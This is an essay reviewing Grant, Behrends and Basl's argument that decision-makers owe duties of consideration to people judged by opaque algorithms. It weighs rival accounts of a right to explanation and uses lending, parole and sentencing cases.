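# Grant, Behrends and Basl on what is owed to people subject to automated decisions

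## Why opaque decision systems might wrong people

A bank deciding whether to issue a loan, or a parole board deciding whether to release a prisoner early, may use a machine-learning program, which extracts statistical patterns from large numbers of past cases. The program predicts whether the applicant will repay or the prisoner will reoffend, and the bank or the board acts on the prediction. Often the people who use such a program cannot tell how it arrived at its output, and sometimes the people who built it cannot either. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, ask whether using opaque methods for such high-stakes decisions is morally problematic and, if so, why. Many scholars already think it is, but the three philosophers point out that there is no widely accepted account of why a transparent system would be morally better. They propose that decision-makers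 owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates those duties.

David Gray Grant wrote his doctoral dissertation at MIT on ethics for artificial agents, worked in Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, which brings ethics into computer science courses, and has since written mainly on fairness in algorithms. Jeff Behrends and John Basl have been his co-authors since the paper's early days. According to Grant's curriculum vitae, they had a version ready for the Rocky Mountain Ethics Congress in August 2020, with the subtitle "Beyond Transparency and Accountability". The published subtitle replaces "Accountability" with "Explanation". The journal *Philosophical Studies* selected the paper after blind review for a special issue on AI ethics and normative theory. It appeared online on 17 August 2023 and, according to the library record,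 in print in January 2025 (volume 182, pages 55 to 85).

### Opacity, transparency and explanation

The *decision-subject* is the person a decision is about, here the borrower or the prisoner. The *decision-maker* is the person or institution, such as a bank, that makes the decision and answers for it, even when software produces the result.

*Opacity* is best understood as a relation between a system and a person. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) calls a system opaque to someone to the extent that they are not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. Transparency is the opposite, and both come in degrees. The same system can be fairly transparent to its engineers but opaque to every borrower it scores.

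Some decision systems are opaque because companies keep them secret. A company may not disclose that it uses a system, or it may not disclose how the system works. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What we informationally owe each other*, mention patents, trade secrets and deliberate obscurity. A bank could end this kind of opacity by publishing its formula, though many borrowers would still need an expert to explain it. Opacity that comes from complexity is harder to remove. Nobody writes down the rules of a neural network, a program that adjusts a great many numerical weights during training, and seeing those weights would not help most experts understand how it reaches its decisions.

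Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* illustrates the contrast with a loan. If the lender uses a decision tree, a series of explicit yes-or-no questions about income, employment and credit history, an analyst can trace the path to a refusal and describe it to the applicant. For models too complex to trace this way, engineers use post-hoc methods such as Shapley values and LIME, which estimate how much each input affected an output but don't reveal the model's internal structure.

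In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) borrows Kathleen Creel's distinction between three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing the general rules that connect inputs to outputs, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out those rules, and run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular person's data. A borrower may have much more use for the rules than for the code.

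Explanations can be causal or normative. A borrower given a causal explanation might learn that her short credit history lowered her score. A normative explanation would give the reasons for counting a short credit history against anyone. She could have a complete causal explanation and still not know whether the bank's practice was defensible.

European Union law already requires some explanation of automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Kim and Routledge (2022) report in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* that some scholars read it as requiring only a general description of the system in advance, while others found in it a right to an explanation after the decision. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more explicit. Article 86 lets people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems ask for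 a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

### What the borrower and the prisoner could complain about

A law can create a claim to explanation without settling whether opacity wronged anybody before it was passed. Listing the good effects of openness does not settle this either. According to a typical list in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), disclosure promotes accountability, improves performance, exposes bias and lets people challenge mistakes. These benefits are worth having, but a closed system that was accurate, fair and subject to outside audit might deliver many of them, which would weaken the argument for opening it. If opacity wrongs the borrower, it must deny her something she has a claim to. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) doubt that any such general claim exists, and those who believe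 in one have offered quite different accounts of it.

Vredenburgh thinks opaque decision systems might wrong people by depriving them of the means to stand up for themselves, which she calls *informed self-advocacy*. This means being able to present their interests to those who make the rules, adapt their conduct to the existing rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. These abilities matter most in institutions that are hierarchical and hard to avoid, where a few people hold authority over many and knowledge of the rules is scattered through the organisation. Such institutions can also be private if they distribute goods that people need as a matter of justice.

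An interest alone does not establish a right. Vredenburgh follows T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as constraints on decision-makers' discretion. Such a constraint must protect a weighty and widespread interest against a threat, do so better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that no one could reasonably reject.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to test whether some evidence about a decision could replace an explanation of it. Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint with the federal employment commission. The evidence was enough for Behm because he had a lawyer in the family. Most people in his position would not have known what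 to make of a red score. They would have needed the employer's reasons for thinking that the test was relevant to the job.

The condition about the burden on decision-makers is harder to meet. A simple explanation may leave out what mattered, a full one may be unreadable, and tailoring explanations to each person would burden decision-makers heavily. Vredenburgh would therefore require only a high-level statement of the rules and the reasons for them, along with free access to experts who can help people use that statement. An Australian program for detecting welfare overpayments shows how useful such a statement can be. The program spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could contest their notices without learning how the program had handled their own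 files.

This is a strong account of the borrower's complaint, at least where she can reapply or appeal. Its weakness is that the value of the explanation depends on what she can do with it. Vredenburgh grants that an explanation of a refused benefit cannot overturn the refusal if there is no appeals process, and treats the right to explanation as one part of a package of rights. Yet a prisoner kept in prison because of an opaque score, with no appeal or second hearing, does not seem to have less to complain about than one who can appeal. The board seems to have wronged him before any question of appeal arose.

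Kim and Routledge begin earlier, when the borrower agrees to the terms of service. Consent normally requires some explanation of what one is consenting to. The company cannot give a complete explanation of a learning system in advance, because it does not know how the system will adapt to new data or what it will infer. Such consent is defective on the traditional view, which holds that consent expresses a person's control over her own affairs. Kim and Routledge therefore turn to Onora O'Neill's work on medical consent and treat the request for consent as an invitation to trust. On their view, the company asks people to rely on it in matters that neither side can foresee, and in doing so commits itself to following the rules.

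Reasonable trust needs evidence, though, and they argue that a company provides it by being prepared to explain itself afterwards. Anyone the system harms or wrongs would have a right to a *remedial* explanation, which identifies what went wrong and who must put it right. Everyone else whose data the company uses would have a right to an *updating* explanation, so that they can decide whether to go on trusting it. Their example of someone owed a remedial explanation is Jamie Heinemeier Hansson. In 2019 her husband received a credit limit twenty times hers on the Apple Card, although the couple filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score, and customer service blamed the algorithm.

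What would a lender have to tell her? Kim and Routledge work this out for a simple model, in which the decision *y* for person *i* is a weighted sum of that person's characteristics:

$$y_i = \beta_0 x_{i,0} + \dots + \beta_k x_{i,k} + \dots + \beta_K x_{i,K}$$

Each *x* is a characteristic, such as income or the age of one's oldest credit account, and each β is its weight, learned in training. A generic explanation names the characteristics with the largest positive and negative weights, once all are on a common scale, so it describes the model but not the individual applicant. A specific explanation names the characteristics with the largest products β<sub>k</sub>x<sub>i,k</sub> for this applicant. Credit age might have only a moderate weight but still strongly affect the decision for someone whose credit history is unusually short. In a neural network, the contribution of one input depends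 on all the others, so this method does not carry over directly, and Kim and Routledge leave the standard for a good explanation of such systems to further research.

The trust account explains why people who have suffered no harm might still have a claim to be kept informed, which the self-advocacy account leaves rather obscure. But it ties that claim to consent. Kim and Routledge concede that where consent is unnecessary, or someone may justifiably do without it, the right to explanation "loses much of its normative ground". The trust account therefore seems to offer little support for such a right in the parole case. A parole board does not need a prisoner's permission to assess how dangerous he is, and he is hardly in a position to withdraw his trust and go elsewhere.

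### Planning a life and understanding it

Vaassen argues that opacity can undermine *autonomy*, the ability to shape one's life according to one's own goals, even in a system that is otherwise beyond reproach. The argument does not depend on consent or on a mistake. Suppose that every application for a government job goes through a program, GOV-1, which selects better candidates than any human panel or rival program. It is fair, people trust it, the government answers for its errors, and rejected applicants can have another system review their case. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants to work for the government therefore cannot tell whether to aim for high grades or an exchange year, or how to balance either against friends and family. Opacity also weakens people's responsibility for how things turn out, since they cannot reliably bring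 about a result when they do not know what produces it.

The example is artificial, but it isolates opacity from the faults that usually accompany it. It also suggests how much a decision-maker should disclose. Applicants need to know the patterns that hold across most cases, such as that a university degree is nearly essential. They don't need to know about a quirk that shifts the odds by a fraction of a percent for a handful of people, or which nodes fired inside the network.

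Vaassen says outright that the argument shows only that transparency is valuable as a means. It gives little reason to provide an explanation that would reveal nothing the person can change. A borrower who learns that a debt counted against him can pay it down, but a prisoner whose risk score rests on his age at first arrest cannot change that age, and on this account it is unclear what he loses by not being told.

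Rubel and colleagues can explain what the prisoner loses. They agree that people need information to act on their plans, a capacity they call practical agency, but they think people also need it for *cognitive agency*, the capacity to understand the important parts of their own lives. They draw on the philosopher Thomas Hill's point that even a kind lie can be an affront to someone's autonomy, whether or not it changes what she does, because it stops her from seeing her situation as it is. Withholding information can have the same effect. The prisoner therefore has a claim to know why he is still in prison, even if he can't use the knowledge.

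The claim has limits, since nobody is entitled to every fact that might help them make sense of their lives. Where the claim rests on practical agency, Rubel and colleagues make its strength depend on how reliable the system is, how far it tracks things the person is responsible for, and how much is at stake. A deeper difficulty is that the person may lack more than information, as two of Rubel and colleagues' own cases illustrate.

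Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost a job at the Red Cross because a background-check company had confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who faced a drug charge. Taylor learned the reason but still did not get the job, and the company said it could not change the sources of its data. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her apartment after a 2015 accident left him unable to speak, walk or look after himself. The manager of the complex ran his name through CrimSAFE, a tenant-screening program, which reported a disqualifying record but gave no date, offence or outcome. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime, but the manager turned him down.

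Rubel and colleagues are surely right that Arroyo had a claim to know more, but the manager did not know more either. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* adds an argument from the needs of decision-makers to a literature that has mostly focused on the recipients of decisions and on the decisions themselves. That argument seems essential in the Arroyo case. If the manager had told her everything he knew about her son's record, she would have learned almost nothing, and he would still have refused a home to a severely injured man without finding out what the man was supposed to have done.

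## The duties of consideration owed to decision-subjects

The manager who turned Mikhail Arroyo away did something wrong before anyone asked him for an explanation. Grant and colleagues look for the problem with opaque systems in what decision-makers do while they are deciding. They propose *duties of consideration* that are "both epistemic and practical in character". Automated systems sometimes lead to violations of these duties, and Grant and colleagues conclude that such violations give decision-makers a weighty reason not to use opaque systems.

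### From consideration to a case against opacity

Reaching that conclusion from the duties takes further steps. The reconstruction below uses definitions, premises and examples that are not Grant and colleagues' own.

To consider someone, in the ordinary sense, is to attend to the facts of their case and let those facts affect what one does. The epistemic duty would then be to make a reasonable effort to learn the facts that bear on the decision and to understand the evidence about them. The practical duty would be to give those facts the weight they deserve when deciding. A parole board that never opens the prisoner's file breaks the epistemic duty. A board that reads the file closely and refuses him anyway, because an election is coming, breaks the practical one. With these definitions the argument might run:

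1. Anyone who makes a high-stakes decision about another person owes that person a reasonable effort to understand the relevant facts and give them due weight.
2. A decision-maker who relies on a prediction can't give due weight to the facts behind it without knowing, at least roughly, which facts they are and how much they counted.
3. An opaque system sometimes keeps the decision-maker from knowing this, and nothing else in the process makes up for it.
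4. So decision-makers who rely on opaque systems sometimes fail to give people the consideration they owe them.
5. Such a failure seriously wrongs the decision-subject, so decision-makers have a weighty reason not to use opaque systems where it would occur.

Premise 1 needs a ground, and the most natural one is the lender's power over the borrower. The lender's decision may determine whether she can buy a home, and she depends on the lender's attention because she can't make the decision herself. This ground doesn't require her to be able to use an explanation to appeal, to have consented to anything, or to be planning her life around the lender's rules. It also means the lender owes the duty *to her*. A bank that lends carelessly may fail its shareholders too, but their complaint is about lost money.

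A private bank has no obligation to lend to an applicant, but she may still have a right to have her application properly considered. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, give some support for this. They acknowledge that the law lets private lenders turn away a creditworthy applicant, but they argue that arbitrary decisions are always wrong unless something outweighs the wrong. Private firms do much to shape the society people live in, so being unelected doesn't exempt them from moral duties.

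How much effort is reasonable presumably depends on the stakes. A parole board should read the whole file, but a lender need not interview the applicant's neighbours, which would be expensive and invade her privacy.

The word "sometimes" makes the thesis easier to defend, since a few convincing cases would establish it, but harder to apply, since a bank would still have to work out whether its own system was one of them. Grant and colleagues also apply the word to automated systems in general, while their conclusion concerns opaque ones. The broader claim seems right, since a lender can have a fully transparent system and ignore everything it reveals. On the reconstruction, opacity may also leave even a conscientious lender unable to do better.

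A *weighty* consideration is one that stronger reasons can outweigh. For example, a doctor may miss a lunch she promised to attend to treat an emergency, but not because she would rather stay at home. Likewise, saving a few minutes on each application wouldn't justify denying people consideration. It is harder to say whether a large gain in accuracy would, and this is one of the main points of dispute about transparency.

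The duties fall on the bank or the board because they are duties to find things out and weigh them, and the software has no such duties. The bank *defers* to the system's output, in the terms of *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, and it chooses to do so.

This doesn't mean that the person who follows the output is always to blame. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* discusses a case from Baum and colleagues in which a recruiter named Herbert rejects an applicant named April on the recommendation of a hiring system. The system is biased against Black women, but it has been accredited, and Herbert justifiably believes that it doesn't have this bias. It is difficult to say whether he is responsible for the discrimination, but April's complaint about consideration doesn't depend on the answer. Herbert may be blameless, and his employer more at fault than he is,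 but nobody who decided about April knew why the system had recommended against her.

### A score of 0.42

A hypothetical loan application helps distinguish the two duties. A lender approves applicants who score at least 0.50, and one applicant scores 0.42. She defaulted on a debt last year during a long hospital stay, which she explains in a letter with her application.

Suppose first that the lender uses a scorecard, which adds or subtracts a set amount for each characteristic. The loan officer can see that the recent default cost the applicant 0.15. Without it she would have scored 0.57 and passed. The officer can now ask whether a default caused by illness tells the lender as much about future repayment as other defaults do. Let *w* be the share of the penalty that the officer thinks the hospital stay cancels. The applicant passes if

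$$0.42 + 0.15w \geq 0.50$$

so *w* must be at least 0.08/0.15, or about 53 percent. An officer who thought that the illness excused half the penalty would raise the score to 0.495 and still refuse the loan. In that case the applicant would get the consideration that the lender owed her, but no money.

Reading the letter and finding the 0.15 are part of the epistemic duty. Choosing a value for *w* and acting on it are part of the practical duty. Although the scorecard makes consideration possible, the officer could still violate the practical duty by stamping "declined" on every file below 0.50.

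Now suppose that the lender uses an opaque model, which returns 0.42 and nothing else. The officer has the same letter, so she knows about the hospital stay, but she doesn't know the size of the penalty, *d*. The condition becomes

$$0.42 + dw \geq 0.50$$

and she can't apply it. If *d* is 0.05, then even excusing the default completely would raise the score only to 0.47. If *d* is 0.30, excusing about 27 percent of it would be enough. In a complex model the penalty may also depend on everything else in the file. The model may even have picked up signs of the illness from other data and allowed for it already, in which case any correction would count it twice.

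Here the officer fails to meet the epistemic duty because she relies on evidence she doesn't understand. That leaves her with no sensible way to weigh the letter against the score, so she fails to meet the practical duty too. She could set the score aside and assess the whole file herself, which might satisfy both duties, but then the lender would no longer be using the model.

The account goes beyond a right to explanation. Suppose the applicant complains, and a month later the lender uses a post-hoc method to tell her, correctly, that the default took 0.15 off her score. She may well be glad to know, but the explanation doesn't change the fact that the hospital stay played no part in the decision. To repair the failure, the officer would have to reopen the file, weigh the letter properly and decide again. The lender would have failed her even if she had never complained or wondered about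 her score.

However, this view implies that the lender also wrongs an applicant whom the opaque model approves at 0.58, since she has had no more consideration than the applicant it rejected, and it seems strained to say so. Perhaps the duty applies with full force only when a decision sets someone back. Or perhaps the lender owes her the same consideration, but she has little reason to mind not getting it.

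Duties about how to decide are familiar from the law. As *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* explains, courts reviewing an official's decision can ask whether the official took the relevant considerations into account and left out the irrelevant ones. The official chooses how much weight to give each relevant consideration. In the English case *Wednesbury*, the court's example of what the law forbids was a decision based on someone's red hair. With automated systems the problem can arise twice, because the system uses various factors to produce a result and a person must then decide how far to rely on it. A lender with an opaque model can decide how far to rely on the result but can't check the factors. This area of law governs public bodies, so it doesn't prove that a bank has similar moral duties, but it does show that such duties are workable.

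The lender might also be able to meet its duties without replacing the model. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) describes a way to identify the reasons for a prediction without opening the "black box", by changing the inputs one at a time and seeing how the output changes. If the officer removed the default from the file and the score rose to 0.57, she would know what she needed to know about the default's effect, though not whether the model had allowed for the illness. Consideration requires some grasp of why the score is low, which she can have without understanding the code. The timing of the test matters more, because a month after the refusal it would only produce another explanation.

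### Whether a human in the loop is enough

The most common safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing. *Owning Decisions* mentions several possible reasons for this right, such as preventing errors, preserving human responsibility and upholding dignity. It also mentions Reuben Binns's argument that only human judgement can do justice to the particulars of an individual case. But the lender with the opaque model already had a loan officer, and she could do very little with the particulars of the applicant's case. Other writers have similar doubts about this safeguard, for reasons that Grant and colleagues need not share.

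The best-known legal test of the safeguard is Eric Loomis's case. After his conviction in 2013 on two charges relating to a drive-by shooting, a Wisconsin judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision. The judge cited Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a set of programs that predict reoffending. The software is a trade secret, so the court and Loomis saw only the scores. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court found no violation of due process, partly because the scores had not determined the sentence and judges were free to disagree with them.

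*Supervising Automated Decisions* disputes this reasoning. A judge who doesn't know the reasons for a prediction can't tell how much weight to give it or when to disagree with it, so the freedom to disagree is of little use. The chapter also argues that people shouldn't override a program that predicts better than they do unaided, and shouldn't use one that predicts worse. In its main historical example, a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, an equation with two variables predicted the grades of 162 college freshmen slightly better than counsellors did. The counsellors also had interviews and many more test results, but they gave too much weight to the same two variables and made no systematic use of the rest.

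The dilemma seems to overlook cases where the officer and the program may do better together than either would alone. A program can be better on average and still lack a fact that the officer has, such as the hospital stay, and an officer who knows this may be able to correct for it. Sarbin's counsellors give us reason to worry that people may make such corrections badly, but they don't show that people should never try.

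The chapter's summary condemns opaque software in general, but its argument is narrower. In *Commonwealth v Foley*, a murder case, investigators found DNA from an unknown person under the victim's fingernail. An expert using a program called TrueAllele put the chance that it came from anyone but the defendant at 1 in 189 billion. The defendant objected that outside scientists couldn't examine the program's code. The court admitted the evidence because scientists can test how reliable a program is without seeing its code, and the chapter endorses that conclusion. If this is right, premise 2 is false as a general claim, because a court can sometimes give a result its proper weight by knowing how often such results are wrong.

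The chapter draws on T. M. Scanlon to explain why predictions about behaviour should be different. When society burdens some people to benefit others, it should where possible let them avoid the burden by choosing appropriately. The full COMPAS assessment covers such things as school performance and whether the defendant's parents separated, and a defendant cannot avoid prison by choosing whether his parents separate. A judge therefore needs to know what a prediction of reoffending rests on. If it rests on anything other than the defendant's own past actions, or on actions that he had no fair chance of knowing might count against him, the judge should give it no weight.

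This is persuasive for prison sentences but less so for lending, because a bank that ignored everything its applicants couldn't help, including low wages, would lend to many people who couldn't repay. The duties of consideration look more flexible here, since they would let the officer reduce the penalty for the default without throwing out the score.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach start from the principle that like cases should be treated alike. They imagine a mortgage lender whose algorithm predicts default accurately and treats equal risks equally. One applicant is a single mother whose career suffered because she lacked reliable childcare. Two others are a couple from a district that lenders once shut out because of its residents' race. A fourth applicant poses the same risk but has faced no such disadvantage. The algorithm treats all four alike, although injustice explains the risk posed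 by the first three but not the fourth.

Decision-makers who rely purely on an algorithm's output to decide how to treat someone, without asking whether it should settle the matter, commit what Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach call *doxastic negligence*, or carelessness in forming beliefs. They can be negligent even if their beliefs turn out to be right. A "deliberative gap" separates the classification "high risk of default" from the decision to refuse a loan, and only people can close it. They need to ask whether a different interest rate or some other help would be better than a refusal, how badly a refusal would hurt this applicant, and whether their own biases are affecting their judgement. If they can't tell how far injustice has disadvantaged the applicant, they should temporarily suspend belief, give the applicant the benefit of the doubt and gather more information.

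This is close to a duty of consideration, since it covers both belief and action, and a decision-maker can break it while reaching the right result. On this view, a person in the loop is necessary but helps only if she deliberates. The complaint differs in that it concerns how applicants compare with one another in an unjust society, and it also applies to transparent systems. An officer who can see that the default counted 0.15 against an applicant would still have to ask what led to the default.

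Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach expect the objection that so much caution would paralyse decision-making. They reply that efficiency is worth little when it spreads injustice on a massive scale, and that a cautious lender can still act, for instance by approving more loans for disadvantaged applicants or treating refusals as open to revision. The reply depends partly on their assumption that decision-makers' biases are more likely to match existing injustice than to oppose it. That assumption is plausible, but it doesn't settle how many doubtful loans a lender should make or who should bear the losses.

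Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, thinks that high-stakes decisions would need a person's endorsement even if an AI system always reached the same conclusions as human experts. Following Stephen Darwall, she holds that people are entitled to *recognition respect* simply because they are moral agents. In high-stakes cases, this respect requires someone to endorse the decision for the particular person it affects, aware of what it will mean for their life, rather than just report the system's conclusion. Her main examples are judges and doctors, who already have duties to particular defendants and patients.

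Susienka also doubts that letting people override automated decisions would solve the problem. People who supervise automated systems face psychological and institutional pressure to go along with them. She quotes Karen Yeung's warning that these supervisors may become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for systems they only partly control. The loan officer who receives an unexplained 0.42 is in much the same position.

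The argument is strongest for the parole board, where a person's liberty is at stake and the board's role is to judge him. It is less clear that a bank has a comparable relationship with each of its thousands of applicants. A fully transparent system that passed sentence by itself would also fail Susienka's test, so the argument is not really about opacity. Bearing the moral weight of a decision is also no substitute for understanding it, since a judge might agonize over Loomis's sentence and still not know what his scores reflected.

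Susienka also goes too far in claiming that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. *Supervising Automated Decisions* better explains what it means to treat someone as an individual. A doctor who decides to ventilate an older but healthy patient relies on facts that are also true of many other people, and she treats him as an individual by not ignoring the relevant facts about him. Susienka herself accepts that automated decisions may sometimes be the best option in an imperfect world, and that people who have suffered from biased courts might reasonably prefer them. She leaves it to the public to decide, through deliberation, where there should be a right to a human decision.

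The loan officer could probably meet both duties if she knew before deciding why the score was low, had time to read the letter, and had the authority to approve someone with a score of 0.42. If she had to clear a hundred files a day, she probably couldn't meet them even with the scorecard.

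## Objections to demanding transparency, and how the paper was received

A lender might object that nobody demanded this much of loan officers, or that borrowers would do better if it bought the most accurate model. Grant and colleagues say in their abstract that they can meet "three major challenges" to the moral importance of transparency, but they don't name them there. The wider literature contains at least four objections that a defense of the duties of consideration would have to answer. Several of them target a right to explanation, which a borrower would claim after the decision, and an argument against that right may not affect a duty about how to decide.

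### Are people any less opaque?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. A loan officer may reject an applicant for being unshaven and sincerely cite his income as the reason. Prejudicial publicity seems to affect judges about as much as jurors, and a judge who explains how much each factor counted towards a sentence doesn't know how her brain arrived at those weights. Yet a House of Lords committee concluded in 2018 that no AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life should be used unless it can fully explain its decisions. No judge could meet that requirement if a full explanation has to cover the decision-maker's inner workings.

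Zerilli and colleagues support some right to explanation. They want it to provide the sort of reasons people ordinarily give one another, which mention beliefs and aims but not neurons. The nearest equivalent for software is to state which factors counted and by how much, or what would have changed the result. For example, a car insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if at most a tenth of her driving had been at night.

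Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that opacity is more dangerous in AI systems than in human minds. The hidden processes in human minds evolved slowly and are much the same from person to person, whereas AI systems change fast and learn from very different data. Hill argues that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, but an opaque model may discriminate, and conceal the discrimination, in new ways. Kasirzadeh and Günther (2022) also think a double standard is sometimes justified.

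This is a good reason to test machines harder than people, but it concerns risk. Hill accepts that the difference might disappear if we had long observed a single kind of opaque AI that changed as slowly as we do. The applicant with the letter about her hospital stay could still complain about a lender that used such a system.

The duties of consideration don't depend on a double standard, because people can break them without any software. The officer who judges by the unshaven face breaks them, and so does one who obeys a senior underwriter with a superb record who never gives reasons. The duties require the officer to read the letter and ask what it shows about repayment, not to know what her neurons are doing. The remedy that Zerilli and colleagues favour, a rough list of factors and weights, would give her much of what she needs, provided she had it before she decided.

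Their evidence raises a bigger problem in another case. Suppose that the underwriter reads the letter herself, thinks for ten minutes and feels that the answer is no, but can't say why. She seems to have considered the applicant, so a defender of the duties needs to explain why a lender hasn't done so when its model takes the same letter as an input. One answer is that the underwriter can ask herself whether she is being fair and change her mind. But if people often misreport their own reasons, this kind of reflection may be less effective than it appears. A defender of the duties should probably accept that much intuitive human judgement falls short too, which makes the duties more demanding than they looked, even for lenders that use no software.

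### Judging decisions by their results

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that the explanations people want from automated systems exist. She assumes we can explain a decision, at least partly, by finding a *difference maker*, a factor without which the decision would have gone the other way. In complex models it may be impossible to find one reliably. Even when we can, people often also want to know why that factor mattered. A short loan history might count against a mortgage applicant because it is evidence of how responsibly she borrows, or only because people with long histories tend to be rich. Taylor thinks asking an automated system for its reasons is like asking a cloud why it rained. The company behind the system may have reasons, but it often keeps them secret.

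Another objection is that transparency would be burdensome. Like Vredenburgh in *The Right to Explanation*, Taylor holds that a right exists only if the case for it justifies the burden it imposes. This right would subject banks, hospitals and police forces to more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to actuaries or bank managers. The case for it must therefore be very strong, though she doesn't think the burden refutes it.

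Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. Her model is the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists feel. If a system consistently favours the rich or holds back social mobility, we can condemn it without finding out how it works. She admits it is unclear how well this approach would protect fairness and individual autonomy.

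Taylor's point about reasons does little to undermine the duties of consideration, because those duties fall on the lender, and it makes sense to ask a lender why it cares about loan history. Her point about difference makers does apply, since it describes the position of the officer with the unexplained 0.42. But Taylor concludes that we should stop asking for explanations that nobody can give, whereas Grant and colleagues would treat the opacity as a reason not to use the system.

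One of Taylor's own examples suggests that a test of outcomes might miss some complaints. In 2020, during the pandemic, calculated grades replaced final exams for many British school students. The calculation took account of how each school was expected to perform, so students at weaker schools got lower grades. Checking the results would reveal that pattern. But even if the averages had come out equal, a brilliant student at a weak school could complain that her grade depended on other people's results. Publishing the formula wouldn't have helped her either, so her complaint is about consideration rather than opacity. Vaassen's GOV-1, the fair and accurate hiring program, would also pass a test of outcomes while leaving applicants unable to plan.

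### Forty fewer errors

The case for judging by outcomes is strongest when the opaque model is more accurate. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it decides correctly 94 percent of the time and a transparent model 90 percent. For every 1,000 applicants, the opaque model makes 60 errors and the transparent one 100. A weighty reason against opacity could then mean accepting 40 more errors for the sake of transparency.

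Let *e* be how bad it is to decide an application wrongly, and *f* how bad it is to decide one without due consideration. If the opaque model denies consideration to all 1,000 applicants and the transparent one to none of them, the opaque model is better overall only if

$$40e > 1000f$$

that is, only if *f* is less than a twenty-fifth of *e*. If the lender owes full consideration only to the people it refuses, and it refuses 300, then *f* has to be less than about 13 percent of *e*. Someone who cares only about outcomes sets *f* at zero and chooses the opaque model every time.

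Nobody can measure *f*, and it is doubtful that a correct decision for one applicant can make up for a wrong done to another. The calculation is still useful because it shows that failures of consideration could outweigh the gain in accuracy even if each were much less serious than an error. This is possible because everyone loses consideration, while the extra accuracy changes the result for relatively few people.

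How much applicants gain from the opaque model depends on which errors it avoids. If it saves 40 creditworthy applicants from refusal, each applicant's chance of being wrongly turned down falls by four percentage points. It would be odd for an applicant to insist on a form of consideration that made her more likely to be refused by mistake. If the 40 avoided errors are all bad loans, applicants give up consideration largely for the lender's benefit, though some are spared a debt they couldn't repay. The lender can't easily tell these cases apart because it never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid, which is a problem for any policy of judging by outcomes.

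The balance would also depend on the kind of decision. If the errors were missed cancers, most patients would surely want the opaque model, and a doctor who refused to use it out of respect for them would not be helping them. Parole is a harder case, because some errors keep harmless people in prison and others endanger the public.

Even where accuracy outweighs the reason against opacity, that reason remains, so the lender should look for a way to keep most of the gain without giving up consideration. For example, an officer could read the file of everyone the model refuses by a narrow margin and test how the score changes when she removes an input. If this review preserved most of the extra accuracy, accuracy would no longer excuse skipping it.

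The 90 percent figure also describes the transparent model working alone. An officer who could see which factors the model had used might catch some of its errors. To close the gap, she would need to correct 40 more errors per 1,000 decisions than she introduced. Sarbin's counsellors predicted grades slightly worse than an equation did, which is a reason not to assume she would succeed. The lender could test this with a trial.

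### Does it matter if there is no right to explanation?

Karlan and Kugelberg deny that there is a right to explanation in most cases. They consider a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on *public reason* (the idea that those who exercise power must justify it in terms that others can accept), and a right to a general explanation of a system of automated decisions. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to achieve what its defenders want. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that an individual decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are "too rare and scattered" to support a right.

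If a general right would rarely help people, that is a good objection to it, because people are supposed to have the right whether or not it would help them on a given occasion. It is a weaker objection to the duties, because Grant and colleagues claim only that the duties are sometimes violated. Their conclusion would matter much less in practice, though, if violations were also rare.

A duty owed to someone gives that person a corresponding right, but here the applicant's right is to consideration rather than an explanation. A lender that weighed her hospital stay carefully, refused her and sent no explanation would have honoured that right. Karlan and Kugelberg could therefore be entirely correct about explanations, and she would still have a right to consideration.

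They also object, more broadly, that defenders of the right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar decisions elsewhere in social and natural science policy, and that nothing justifies the difference. Medicine raises a comparable problem, and Taylor cites Alex London's point that many well-supported treatments have no good explanation, with or without AI. If a doctor may prescribe a drug because it works, it is unclear why a lender can't use a score for the same reason.

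Part of the answer is that the doctor usually knows more than the success rate. She knows what sort of patients took part in the trials, so she can consider whether kidney disease makes the patient an exception. The officer with an unexplained 0.42 can't do the same for the hospital stay. But if a lender knows when its model tends to fail, and can check whether that applies to an applicant, the comparison with medicine supports using the model. The duties would then require much less transparency than the word "opaque" suggests.

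### A justification instead of an explanation

Some philosophers think that people who demand transparency are asking for the wrong thing. On their view, people need *justifiability*, a system's ability to help them understand why its decision is correct. The reasons a decision is correct can be quite different from how the system reached it. These philosophers imagine a black-box model paired with a second program that writes an argument for each recommendation. The argument has to be good, and the people involved have to be able to follow it, but it need not match anything that happened inside the black box.

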